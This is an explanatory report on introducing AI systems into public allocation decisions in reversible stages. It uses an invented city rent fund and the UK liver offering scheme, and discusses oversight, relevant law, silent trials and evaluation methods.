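# Handing allocation decisions to an AI system in reversible stages

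## The three stages and the terms used to describe them

An allocation decision settles who gets how much of something scarce. Officials make such decisions when they award housing grants, assign school places or divide nursing hours among wards. They have long used points schemes, waiting lists, panels and lotteries to do it. An AI system can take over part of this work in three stages. First, it records what it would have decided, and nobody acts on the record. Then it advises the officials who decide. Later, it decides some cases alone, within limits. The organisation can return it to an earlier stage at any point.

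Writers on AI agents (software that uses tools such as databases and email to carry out multi-step tasks) now usually recommend introducing them gradually. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for instance, compares this approach with the development of self-driving cars and favours moving agents in steps from assisting people to acting under supervision. However, some of the most detailed schemes come from technical operations, which differ from allocation in ways that matter at every stage.

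### Why allocation is harder to hand over than a technical task

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a ladder for agents that repair faults in a large computer network. On the lowest rung, the agent suggests a repair and a human carries it out. On the next, the agent carries out repairs that a human has approved, and on the one above that, it acts first and a human reviews the repair afterwards. To move up a rung, an agent must meet fixed thresholds for a minimum period on several measures, including how often automatic rollbacks undo its repairs. The method suits this task because the people involved want much the same thing, a working network, and can agree on whether they have it.

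Each applicant for a scarce good wants it for themselves, and applicants and the public also disagree about what a fair division is. A rent fund could give priority to the households in the deepest trouble, those whose eviction a grant would most probably prevent, or those that have waited longest. Each rule produces a different list of recipients from the same facts. A system could match one list perfectly and another poorly, and the number of rollbacks would not show which list was right. Measuring how often the system agrees with officials does not settle this either, because it takes the officials' view of fairness as the standard. Someone with the authority to choose the standard has to do so before anyone can say that the system performs well.

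*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) cites a finding by Diebel and colleagues (2025) that people see decisions fully delegated to AI as procedurally less fair than decisions in which a human remains involved, and that this erodes their trust in the responsible official. An allocation system can therefore lose public support even if it makes no more errors than before.

### An invented example: the city rent fund

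The city and numbers in this example are invented. The city's emergency rent fund receives 10,000 applications a year and can pay 2,000 grants. Officials sort the applications by the fund's criteria and award 1,600 grants to clear cases. Another 800 applicants are borderline, and the criteria give no good reason to prefer one to another. The fund draws lots among them for the remaining 400 grants, so each has a 50% chance. The other 7,600 applicants receive nothing.

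Because households compete for a fixed number of grants, an error that favours some of them takes grants from others. Suppose an AI system takes over the sorting and wrongly moves 100 borderline households into the clear group. Their chance of a grant rises from 50% to certainty, so together they gain 50 grants on average. The fund has 300 grants left for the 700 households still in the lottery, so the chance of each falls to about 43%. Together, those 700 households lose the same 50 grants on average. None of them could discover this from a refusal letter, since losing a lottery at 43% looks the same as losing it at 50%. The accounts wouldn't reveal the error either, because the fund still pays 2,000 grants.

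### What happens if no human does anything

One question defines the three stages: once the system has produced its output, what happens if no human does anything?

| Stage | What the system does in the invented fund | What happens if no human does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | It sorts real applications and stores the results where the deciding officials cannot see them | The application stays open, and the stored result has no bearing on it |
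| Advisory | It shows an official a recommendation for each application | The application stays open, with a recommendation attached, until an official decides |
| Control | It grants or refuses applications of the types assigned to it | The grant or refusal takes effect |

Other writers call the tracking stage shadow mode or a silent trial. It differs from the advisory stage only in who sees the output, so it is easy to spoil. Once an official looks up the stored result before deciding, the system is in effect advisory.

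The question also helps classify arrangements with misleading names. A system that publishes a list of grants on Monday and pays them on Friday unless an official objects is in the control stage. Even if officials read every list carefully, the grants are paid without their approval. A less obvious case is a system that only ranks files, leaving officials to decide each one. If the money can run out before officials reach the last files, those applicants lose because of a ranking that no human approved, so the system is in the control stage at least for the ranking.

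A system can be in different stages for different kinds of case. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents, assigns autonomy skill by skill, starting with an observe-only stage. Under this approach, the system in the invented fund could decide clear cases alone while it only tracks the borderline ones. Its operating limits are the case types, amounts and conditions within which it may decide alone.

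A gate is a test, fixed in advance, that a system must pass before it moves up a stage. *The Digital Apprentice* requires a human to authorise every move up. The first move, after the initial observation period, needs only that authorisation, but each later move also needs evidence of competence in the skill concerned. Demotion means moving the system back to an earlier stage or switching it off. The fallback is the people, rules and equipment that then take over. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation or reverses its action. A track record consists of the documented results of one version of a system on known cases under known conditions, so a new version starts without one.

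"Reversible" describes the arrangement much more than the decisions made under it. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorised it, and they place payments among the actions that are costly to undo. The city can demote its system in an afternoon, but that will not recover money a household has already spent or restore a flat to a family that lost it after a wrongful refusal. Neither decision would have been easier to reverse if an official had approved it.

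### Where the idea of levels comes from

Most of these schemes are based on a scale from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it, focusing on vehicles that do part of the work themselves under human supervision. Their ten-level scale runs from the human doing everything to the computer acting without regard to the human. At a level near the middle, the computer acts unless the human stops it in time, much like the Friday payments above.

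According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a reply to the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, though the 1978 report had never set out to give any. The complaint still partly applies to anyone who treats the levels as a timetable, because a scale describes positions without giving a reason to move up a level or a test for when to do so. A staged introduction has to add both the reason and the test.

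A single scale also hides differences in how far each part of a decision is automated, and these matter a good deal for allocation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the invented fund, the system might collect tenancy and income records without help and estimate each household's risk of eviction, while an official makes the choice and ordinary payment software sends the money. Automation would then be low for choice and high for the other three functions.

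The official formally decides every case, but she relies on facts the system selected and a risk estimate she may be unable to check. This calls for caution because, as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An official who used to interview applicants and now reads summaries has a different job, even if her formal powers are the same. Anyone judging an advisory system should therefore ask about all four functions, because "a human makes the final decision" covers only one of them.

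### What a system can do and what it may do

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice that developers make. Their five levels are based on the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A more capable agent therefore does not necessarily belong on a higher level. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has less autonomy than a modest one that runs unattended on a narrow task.

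Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can technically do on a five-point scale. They then choose a permitted level no higher than that rating, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who would answer for a failure. Human organisations do the same with staff, who may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval.

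The company limits two of its working systems to one level below their capability ratings. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has a capability rating of four, but the company limits it to level three, under human supervision, because a badly judged repair could corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers draw conclusions from about 20,000 field reports a year. Reviewers rated its capability at three but limited it to giving advice, which is level two, because nobody can check its outputs against an independent correct answer and a wrong equipment choice is largely irreversible once the equipment is down the well. Allocation looks more like the second case. The fund never observes what would have happened to a refused household if it had received the grant, and an eviction is hard to undo.

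These are one company's descriptions of its own practice, and Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of their framework to future work. The cases show that an organisation can keep the two ratings apart, but not whether doing so prevents harm. Keeping them apart has one clear practical advantage, which is that the company can raise or lower a system's permitted level without reassessing its capability. For the invented city, this would mean that it could demote the system without proof that it had become worse, for example because there were too few staff to check its work or because the fund's rules had changed.

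*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A high score on a supplier's tests is evidence about what the system could do with the city's applications. Whether the city should let the system decide them is a separate question, which may already be settled by law for some decisions.

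### Trust, dependence and two rival expectations

This report distinguishes four terms that are easily confused. Trust is a person's expectation, right or wrong, that the system will do well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, which an official with forty files due by the evening may do without trusting it much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is one way reliance goes wrong. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from people's belief that the right exists; philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from. Dependence is a state in which giving up the system has become too difficult to be a real option. The invented fund would be dependent if the last official able to sort 10,000 applications by hand had retired.

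Supporters of gradual introduction expect it to build trust in the system. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) requires a medical system to earn authority through accumulated evidence, stable behaviour, control of risks and the results of human review. Even then, the framework allows the system only a limited role in defined uses, under continued supervision. It treats trust as a measurable property of the system rather than a person's expectation, but the same hope applies to the rent fund. Officials would watch the system handle a year of real applications, learn where it errs, and come to expect about as much from it as it can deliver.

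The rival expectation is that the same gradual steps entrench dependence, even though no single step looks like giving up control. This view has roots in the study of factories and process plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge discussed how automation may enlarge the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove. The usual design left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. In the rent fund, the worry is that officials who stop deciding clear cases lose the practice they need for difficult ones, while the city, seeing that the system can handle the work, leaves vacant posts unfilled. Feng and colleagues likewise list the loss of human skills among the harms that may build up slowly.

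Rules for quick demotion address part of this worry. To counter premature delegation, *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, makes promotion slow and lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval. Such a rule helps only while people are still able to take the work back.

The two expectations can be hard to distinguish from outside. Both fit a fund where, after five years, officials accept nearly every recommendation and nobody proposes switching the system off. Both could even be correct about the same fund, if its officials had good reason to trust the system but could no longer manage without it. To tell them apart, the city would have to find out whether its officials still notice the system's errors and whether they could process a year's applications without it.

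## Choosing which decisions to delegate

The invented city must choose which decision to give an AI system before it can record what the system would have decided. "Who gets a rent grant" is too broad, because an award depends on several smaller decisions. Even if a system is good at one of them, the city may be wrong to let it make another.

### The parts of an allocation

The table splits the fund's work into seven parts.

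| Part | The question in the invented fund | What evidence can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Should the fund prevent the most evictions or help the worst-off households? | Which rule best serves a goal, once someone has chosen it |
| Eligibility | Which conditions must a household meet, and does this one meet them? | Whether a household meets a condition, but not which conditions are right |
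| Weights | How much should need, expected benefit and waiting time each count? | Who gains and who loses under each set of weights |
| Prediction | How likely is this household to lose its home with a grant, and without one? | How close the estimates come to what happens, where anyone can observe it |
| Ranking | In what order do the applications come out? | Whether the software applies the rules correctly |
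| Exceptions | Which cases should leave the normal route? | How often the normal route fails, and for whom |
| Appeals | Who may contest a result, and on what grounds? | How often appeals succeed and how long they take |

If two people disagree about how likely a household is to lose its home, they can wait and see, at least when the household receives no grant. A system can usefully take over predictions like this one, and it can apply a ranking rule more consistently than a tired official. But more data won't settle a disagreement about values, such as which of the fund's rival priority rules to use. In practice, predictions and value choices are hard to keep apart because a value choice can look like a technical setting, as in the UK's scheme for allocating donated livers.

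### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for allocating donated livers. The scheme ranks patients automatically, though it uses a statistical formula rather than a modern AI system. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the organisation expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

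Those aims came first. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that a working group set up in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from registration. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared the existing local allocation with three rules, which favoured need, utility and benefit (the life-years a transplant would add). The benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life-years.

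The simulation could show which rule best met the chosen aims, but not whether those aims were right. *Benefit in liver transplantation* explains that need and benefit compete because the sickest patients are often so ill when they receive a liver that they survive for less time afterwards. According to *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, there is still no consensus on whether benefit should count in allocation.

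The current policy gives super-urgent patients first call on livers from adult donors who have died by brain-stem criteria. Several smaller groups follow, including patients who need a combined transplant. Most other adults wait on a list where the software calculates a score for each patient and each liver, using 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor:

benefit score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

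The patient with the highest score on the benefit list receives the first offer. Patients with a "variant syndrome", such as intractable itching caused by liver disease, are on a separate list ordered by waiting time. For each liver that reaches this point, the software picks a list at random, with a 90% chance of the benefit list and a 10% chance of the waiting-time list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* confirms that the draw works as intended, with 4,419 of 4,910 livers going to the benefit list and 491 to the waiting-time list. The organisation based the 10% on the share of new registrations with a variant syndrome, which is reasonable, but no evidence could show that 10% is the fair share.

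How to treat near-ties is a less visible choice. The software calculates scores to five decimal places, more precisely than anyone can predict survival, so a negligible difference can determine who receives the first offer. The invented rent fund instead draws lots among borderline households.

Surgeons still decide whether to accept a liver. However, when a liver is offered to a named patient, the surgeon can decline it but cannot give it to another patient. Nobody approves the order of patients for each liver beforehand. The scheme is therefore in the control stage for the ranking, even though a human decides on every transplant.

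### How a five-year limit can reverse the order

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations objected that the formula counts survival only up to five years after a transplant. They argued that this understates the benefit for younger people. The scheme began with this limit because longer records were not available.

In a hypothetical example, an older patient would live for 1 year without a transplant and 10 years with one, while a younger patient would live for 3 years without one and 30 years with one. Over their whole lives, the transplant would add 9 years for the older patient and 27 for the younger. With a five-year limit, it adds 4 years for the older patient (5 − 1) and only 2 for the younger (5 − 3). The limit puts the older patient first, even though every prediction is correct.

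A modelling study that the organisations cite found a similar pattern in patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. Standard measures of disease severity did not differ between patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49. The formula also predicted nearly equal survival after a transplant, with medians of 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, out of a maximum of about 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. Almost all of the difference in their scores therefore came from how long the formula predicted they would survive on the waiting list.

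Two disputes remain. The first is whether the predictions of 263 and 861 days are accurate. According to the study, the waiting-list data is subject to biases. Better data could help resolve this dispute, though nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the transplant. The second is how far into the future to count survival. More years of records make a longer limit possible, but they cannot show whether 20 extra years for one person should outweigh saving another from death within months.

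The patient organisations also wanted the score to include quality of life. The score measures only length of life, and several patients described years on the list as existing rather than living. The organisations acknowledged that quality of life is hard to measure across diseases. But leaving it out is also a choice to give it a weight of zero.

### The complaint and the response

The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The headline is misleading because the gap had roughly quadrupled, not the wait. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, drawing on the BBC's investigation, put the gap before 2018 at about 40 days. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan,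 Wang and colleagues made the more serious charge that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they became.

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions had to be made and that the system was saving lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) supported this for the first two years, when deaths on the list fell and survival after transplantation did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. According to the ninety-month review, within a year of joining the list, between 6% and 12% of patients in each yearly group since 2018 had died waiting or left because their condition had worsened, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of this period, so comparing results before and after the scheme began can't isolate the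 effect of the formula.

Both sides could be right. The Edinburgh study, though critical of the scheme, noted that death rates had evened out across age groups after the scheme began. A formula can save lives overall and still make younger patients wait longer, and we can't tell from mortality figures whether that trade-off is fair.

NHS Blood and Transplant did make some changes to the score. Its *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* reports that an attempt to update the score gave unexpected results. The organisation's liver committee then agreed in 2021 which years' registrations to use as the baseline, and the new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, the organisation set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the calculation for patients without cancer.

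A formal review then appears to have gone much further. *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the review's draft report, comes from PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis. According to *NLOS*, the draft recommended that a revised scheme should no longer use age as an unadjusted variable, that a needs-based score should include quality of life, and that patients should be able to appeal against their priority. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. The policy in force from October 2025 still listed age among the patient characteristics.

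The charity also complained that some previously agreed changes had not been made after more than five years. Anyone planning a new system can avoid part of this problem by keeping the value settings (the time limit, the weights, the share reserved for each list) separate from the predictive model, so that officials can change them without rebuilding the model. Each setting also needs a named person or committee with the power to revise it.

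### Picking the first slice

The best decisions to delegate first are those where a single error does little harm and the organisation can undo its effect on the person, not just correct the accounts. The results should also be visible within months, since otherwise the organisation must either wait for years or move to the next stage without evidence. People should already be making these decisions, with a record of how well they do it, because an error rate of 4% is hard to judge unless the organisation knows whether its officials' rate is 2% or 10%.

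Four candidates from the invented fund fare very differently on these criteria.

| Possible first slice | Cost of one error | Can the city undo it for the household? | Results within months? | Human baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that an application is complete | A few days' delay | Yes, if the application keeps its place | Yes | Yes, clerks do this now |
| Approving clear awards | Up to one grant, taken from the lottery | Yes, until the draw | Partly: a second official can check the sorting, but not whether the grant prevented an eviction | Yes |
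| Refusing clear refusals | Possibly a home | Only if an appeal succeeds in time | Partly: nobody sees what a grant would have done | Yes |
| Choosing among borderline households | A fair chance of a grant | No, once the money is spent | No, because there is no agreed right answer | No, the fund draws lots |

The completeness check is the clear choice to delegate, but it is harmless only if the city designs it well. Some applicants will not answer a letter asking for a missing payslip. If the fund then closes their files, a letter sent by mistake has the same effect as a refusal. The city should therefore have an official contact the household before the fund closes a file.

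Approving clear awards is less safe than it looks, because every wrongful award leaves one fewer grant for the lottery. Each such error lowers a borderline household's chance by only about 0.1 percentage points, but one more household still goes without a grant, so the city should count the total loss from an error rather than the loss per person. Public tenders, which Albania's government said in 2025 it would hand to an AI system, would be a poor starting point by these criteria, because the sums are large and problems with a contract can take years to appear.

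These criteria largely select the work where a system makes the least difference, which is a fair objection to them. The city still gains practice in monitoring a system, correcting it and switching it off while mistakes do little harm. But a year of accurate completeness checks would not show that the system can judge need, so each later slice of decisions needs its own evidence.

### What the law allows

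The law can rule out delegating a slice of decisions even if it passes every practical test. Suppose the invented city is in the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone an emergency rent grant would very probably have such an effect.

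Article 22 allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Someone facing eviction is hardly free to refuse consent, so a public fund would normally need authorisation in law, however good the system's track record. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so the city should check the text in force before relying on any exception. The UK has already loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

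The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A system that only prepares a decision can sometimes fall outside the high-risk class, but not if it profiles individuals, as a system that gives each household a risk score would.

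The duties for benefit systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

US federal agencies' use of AI is governed by memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using a system that falls short unless they obtain a waiver.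 The memorandum does not bind cities, so an American rent fund would instead be subject to state and local law and any conditions attached to federal money.

### When advice counts as a decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a person a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

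The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get a proper explanation from either company. The lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not be treated as having made a decision.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how strongly the official's decision draws on the system's output, even if the system is called advisory. Suppose the system in the invented fund recommends 7,600 refusals and officials accept 7,590 of them. This alone proves little, because they might have refused the same households without the system. But if they spent a few seconds on each file, or had often granted similar applications before the system arrived, the city would struggle to deny that they were drawing strongly on the system's recommendations. The US "principal basis" test raises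 a similar problem for federal agencies, since an official's signature does not change what the decision was based on.

The city could argue that the ruling does not apply to its system. The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, whereas the city would run its own system, hold the data and be responsible for the refusal, so a court might find no gap in protection. Relying on that argument would be risky, particularly since reviewers can start approving recommendations without checking them.

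The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, gives more cautious advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the process is automated and to oversee it accordingly. It presents this as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on each suspect but frequently followed the rating.

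The safest course for the invented city is to obtain legal authority for automated refusals before the advisory stage begins. If it can't, it should give officials the documents and enough time to reach their own view, and keep evidence that they do. The tracking stage is less of a problem under Article 22 because nobody sees the system's results, so no official can rely on them. The GDPR's other rules still apply to the applicants' data.

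## Stage one: recording and predicting without acting

Hospitals have published a good deal about their experience with the tracking stage, which they usually call a silent trial. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

Calling a test a silent trial guarantees little about its quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review led by the university's researchers, who found no formal guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how hospitals ran them. Some trials used measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. An official whose supplier claims a successful silent trial should therefore ask how the supplier ran it.

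### Setting up the record

The city first freezes the model, its settings, its instructions and the software that feeds it data for the whole run, because a new version would start without a track record. The software that Campanella and colleagues built for pathology laboratories stores the model's name and version with every result. It also keeps a log that staff can use to work out which cases it found, which it processed and which failed. The city needs to count the failures too, because a system that cannot read one application in twenty may look accurate on the other nineteen.

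The system must store each recommendation before the official decides, using only what is on file at that moment. Otherwise, later information can easily get into the test. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which tenants facing eviction would become homeless. Early on, one of the strongest predictors was whether the database held a tenant's real age or an estimate. The county overwrote the age whenever a tenant used a service that recorded it, so the entry partly revealed who had gone to social services after the date of the prediction. This problem, called data leakage, makes a model look good on old records. Storing each recommendation in advance prevents it.

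Hiding the system's results from staff takes care. In the trial described in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital finalised each decision before putting their question to a chatbot. This kept the chatbot's answer from influencing that decision, but its answers could still influence later ones, since a nurse who has read forty of them has a fair idea of what the next will be. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) used a stricter design in *The silent trial*, in which a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and the clinicians saw none of them. The invented city should use this stricter design.

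Before any results arrive, the city also writes down which outcomes it will measure, over what period and for which groups of applicants. Otherwise someone will be tempted to pick a measure the system happens to do well on. For the rent fund, the main outcome might be eviction within a fixed number of months, with separate figures for families with children, disabled applicants and people who applied in a second language.

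The last preparation is to choose what to compare the system with. A simple rule is as important a comparison as the officials' decisions. In the invented fund, officials refuse 7,600 of 10,000 applications, so a program that refused everybody would agree with them 76% of the time. Vajiac and colleagues compared their models with rules that need no AI. On past data, their best models produced lists of 100 tenants, of whom about 20 went on to use homelessness services within a year. Ranking tenants by how recently they had last used such services identified 15. Ranking them by how long they had waited since a court order for eviction, which roughly imitates the county's first-come-first-served queue, identified 3. A clerk with a spreadsheet could therefore achieve most of the improvement over the queue by ranking tenants by their last use of services. A model with about 7,000 variables may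 well be justified, but its cost should be weighed against the five extra people it identifies compared with that simple rule, rather than the 17 extra compared with the queue.

### Faults that appear only on live cases

The trial by Kwong and colleagues shows why a good result on old data is not enough. Their model used ultrasound images to estimate whether infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. They trained it on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On scans held back from training, the model's AUROC was 0.90.

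From August to December 2020, the team ran the model silently on 523 new scans from 150 patients, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model classed every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, but the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped.

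That figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the researchers had tried several repairs on the same scans. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 further scans, where it scored 0.91. This score is better evidence because those scans were new to the model. A rent fund's system could have the same kind of fault if it was trained on scanned paper forms and the city then moved applications online.

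Even with a score of 0.91, a model can raise many false alarms. At the threshold the team used, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the others. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney, so it would have flagged about 365 scans, roughly 290 of them false alarms. When places are scarce, each false alarm can take a place from somebody else. Vajiac and colleagues counted how many people in the top 100 were correctly identified, because the county could help about 100 people a month. The invented city should likewise judge the system on the households that would receive its grants.

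The kidney trial's results by group need similar care. The model caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six scans of such kidneys. Among children with left-sided swelling, it cleared 48% of the unobstructed kidneys, although the article's text reports more than 50% for every group. A city that names its groups in advance can check whether a year of applications will include enough cases from each, and extend the run if it won't.

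Silent running also exposes mistakes in how the developers selected their test cases. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, gives the example of excluding patients for a reason nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. Similarly, a developer might test a rent-fund system only on applications that households did not later withdraw, but nobody can know which applications those are when the system is running live.

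### Agreement with officials

In the kidney trial, the "correct" answer was whether surgeons eventually operated. If they sometimes operate on children who would have recovered anyway, a model that predicts those operations is scored as correct. Kwong and colleagues list as a limitation that the decision to operate varies with the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. The Singapore trial has the same weakness, because staff recorded whether the chatbot's answer matched what they had decided with the senior doctor.

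For the rent fund, a high rate of agreement would show that the system can imitate the officials, including their bad habits. If they tend to refuse people whose letters are confused, the system may learn to do so as well. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied American judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. They built one model to predict what defendants would do and another to predict what judges would do. The model of the judges suggested that they treat irrelevant differences between cases as informative. A system trained to agree with those judges would have reproduced the error. The model of the defendants performed far better in simulation, where crime fell by up to about a quarter with no change in the number of people jailed.

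The cases where the system and the official disagree are therefore the most useful part of the record. The city could take a random sample of them, remove any sign of which result came from the system, and ask two experienced officials to apply the fund's criteria afresh. This works when the criteria are enough to decide a case, as they should be for clear awards and clear refusals. The review would show whether the system or the official applied the criteria more accurately, but not whether a grant would have kept the family in its home.

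### Outcomes that nobody observes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty with that last question, which is that the available outcomes often depend on earlier human choices. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), researchers have known about a version of this problem in medicine since at least 1983: estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients have the definitive examination.

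D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a student, while advising a company that made small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no such data when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved. For those refused loans, an analyst can at best calculate the result if all the applicants had repaid and the result if none had. The range between the two results widens as the model would approve more of the people whom the officers refused.

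The same reasoning applies to the invented fund. Suppose the system would have funded 100 households that officials refused outright, and 25 of them were later evicted. If a grant never causes an eviction, those 100 grants would have prevented between 0 and 25 evictions. Tracking more such households would not narrow the range relative to the number of households, because we still wouldn't know whether a grant would have kept each evicted household in its home.

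Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, which they call contraction. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are on record. The algorithm then selects the riskiest of them for jail until its release rate equals that of a stricter judge, and the analyst compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. If the courts assign cases more or less at random, the comparison is fair even though judges see things that are not in the file.

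Contraction suits bail because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so only the outcome of release is unknown. With a rent fund, both outcomes are unknown because a household may lose its home with or without a grant, and the city sees each household under only one of the two decisions.

On 1 September 2022, the model in Allegheny County's live trial listed the 100 tenants it rated most likely to become homeless, while the county carried on with its usual process. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, compared with about 2% of all tenants facing eviction. The result confirmed that the model's performance on old data was real. But with only 100 people, chance could easily move the figure by eight in either direction, so the trial could not show that the model beats a simple rule that finds 15.

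Twelve people on the list received rental assistance through the usual process, and 4 of them still used homelessness services. Some of the other 8 may have kept a home only because of the money. Without the assistance, the total would have been between 22 and 30, so Vajiac and colleagues treat 22 as a lower bound, assuming the assistance works. They say their data cannot show whether it does, or for whom, and they planned a randomised trial to find out. A tenant at very high risk may need far more than one month's arrears, in which case the same money would do more good elsewhere.

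### What the lottery can show

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would have performed using data gathered under another. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials as preparation for an expensive randomised trial. The simplest method looks only at the cases where the old procedure happened to make the decision that the new rule would have made. It then gives extra weight to the cases where such a match was unlikely:

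estimated eviction rate = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ × yᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here n is the number of households. For household i, yᵢ is 1 if it lost its home and 0 if it did not, and mᵢ is 1 if the actual decision matched the new rule's choice and 0 otherwise. The probability that the old procedure would make the actual decision is pᵢ. The method is called inverse probability weighting because it divides by pᵢ. A household that had a one-in-four chance of the decision it received counts four times, for itself and for three similar households that were treated differently.

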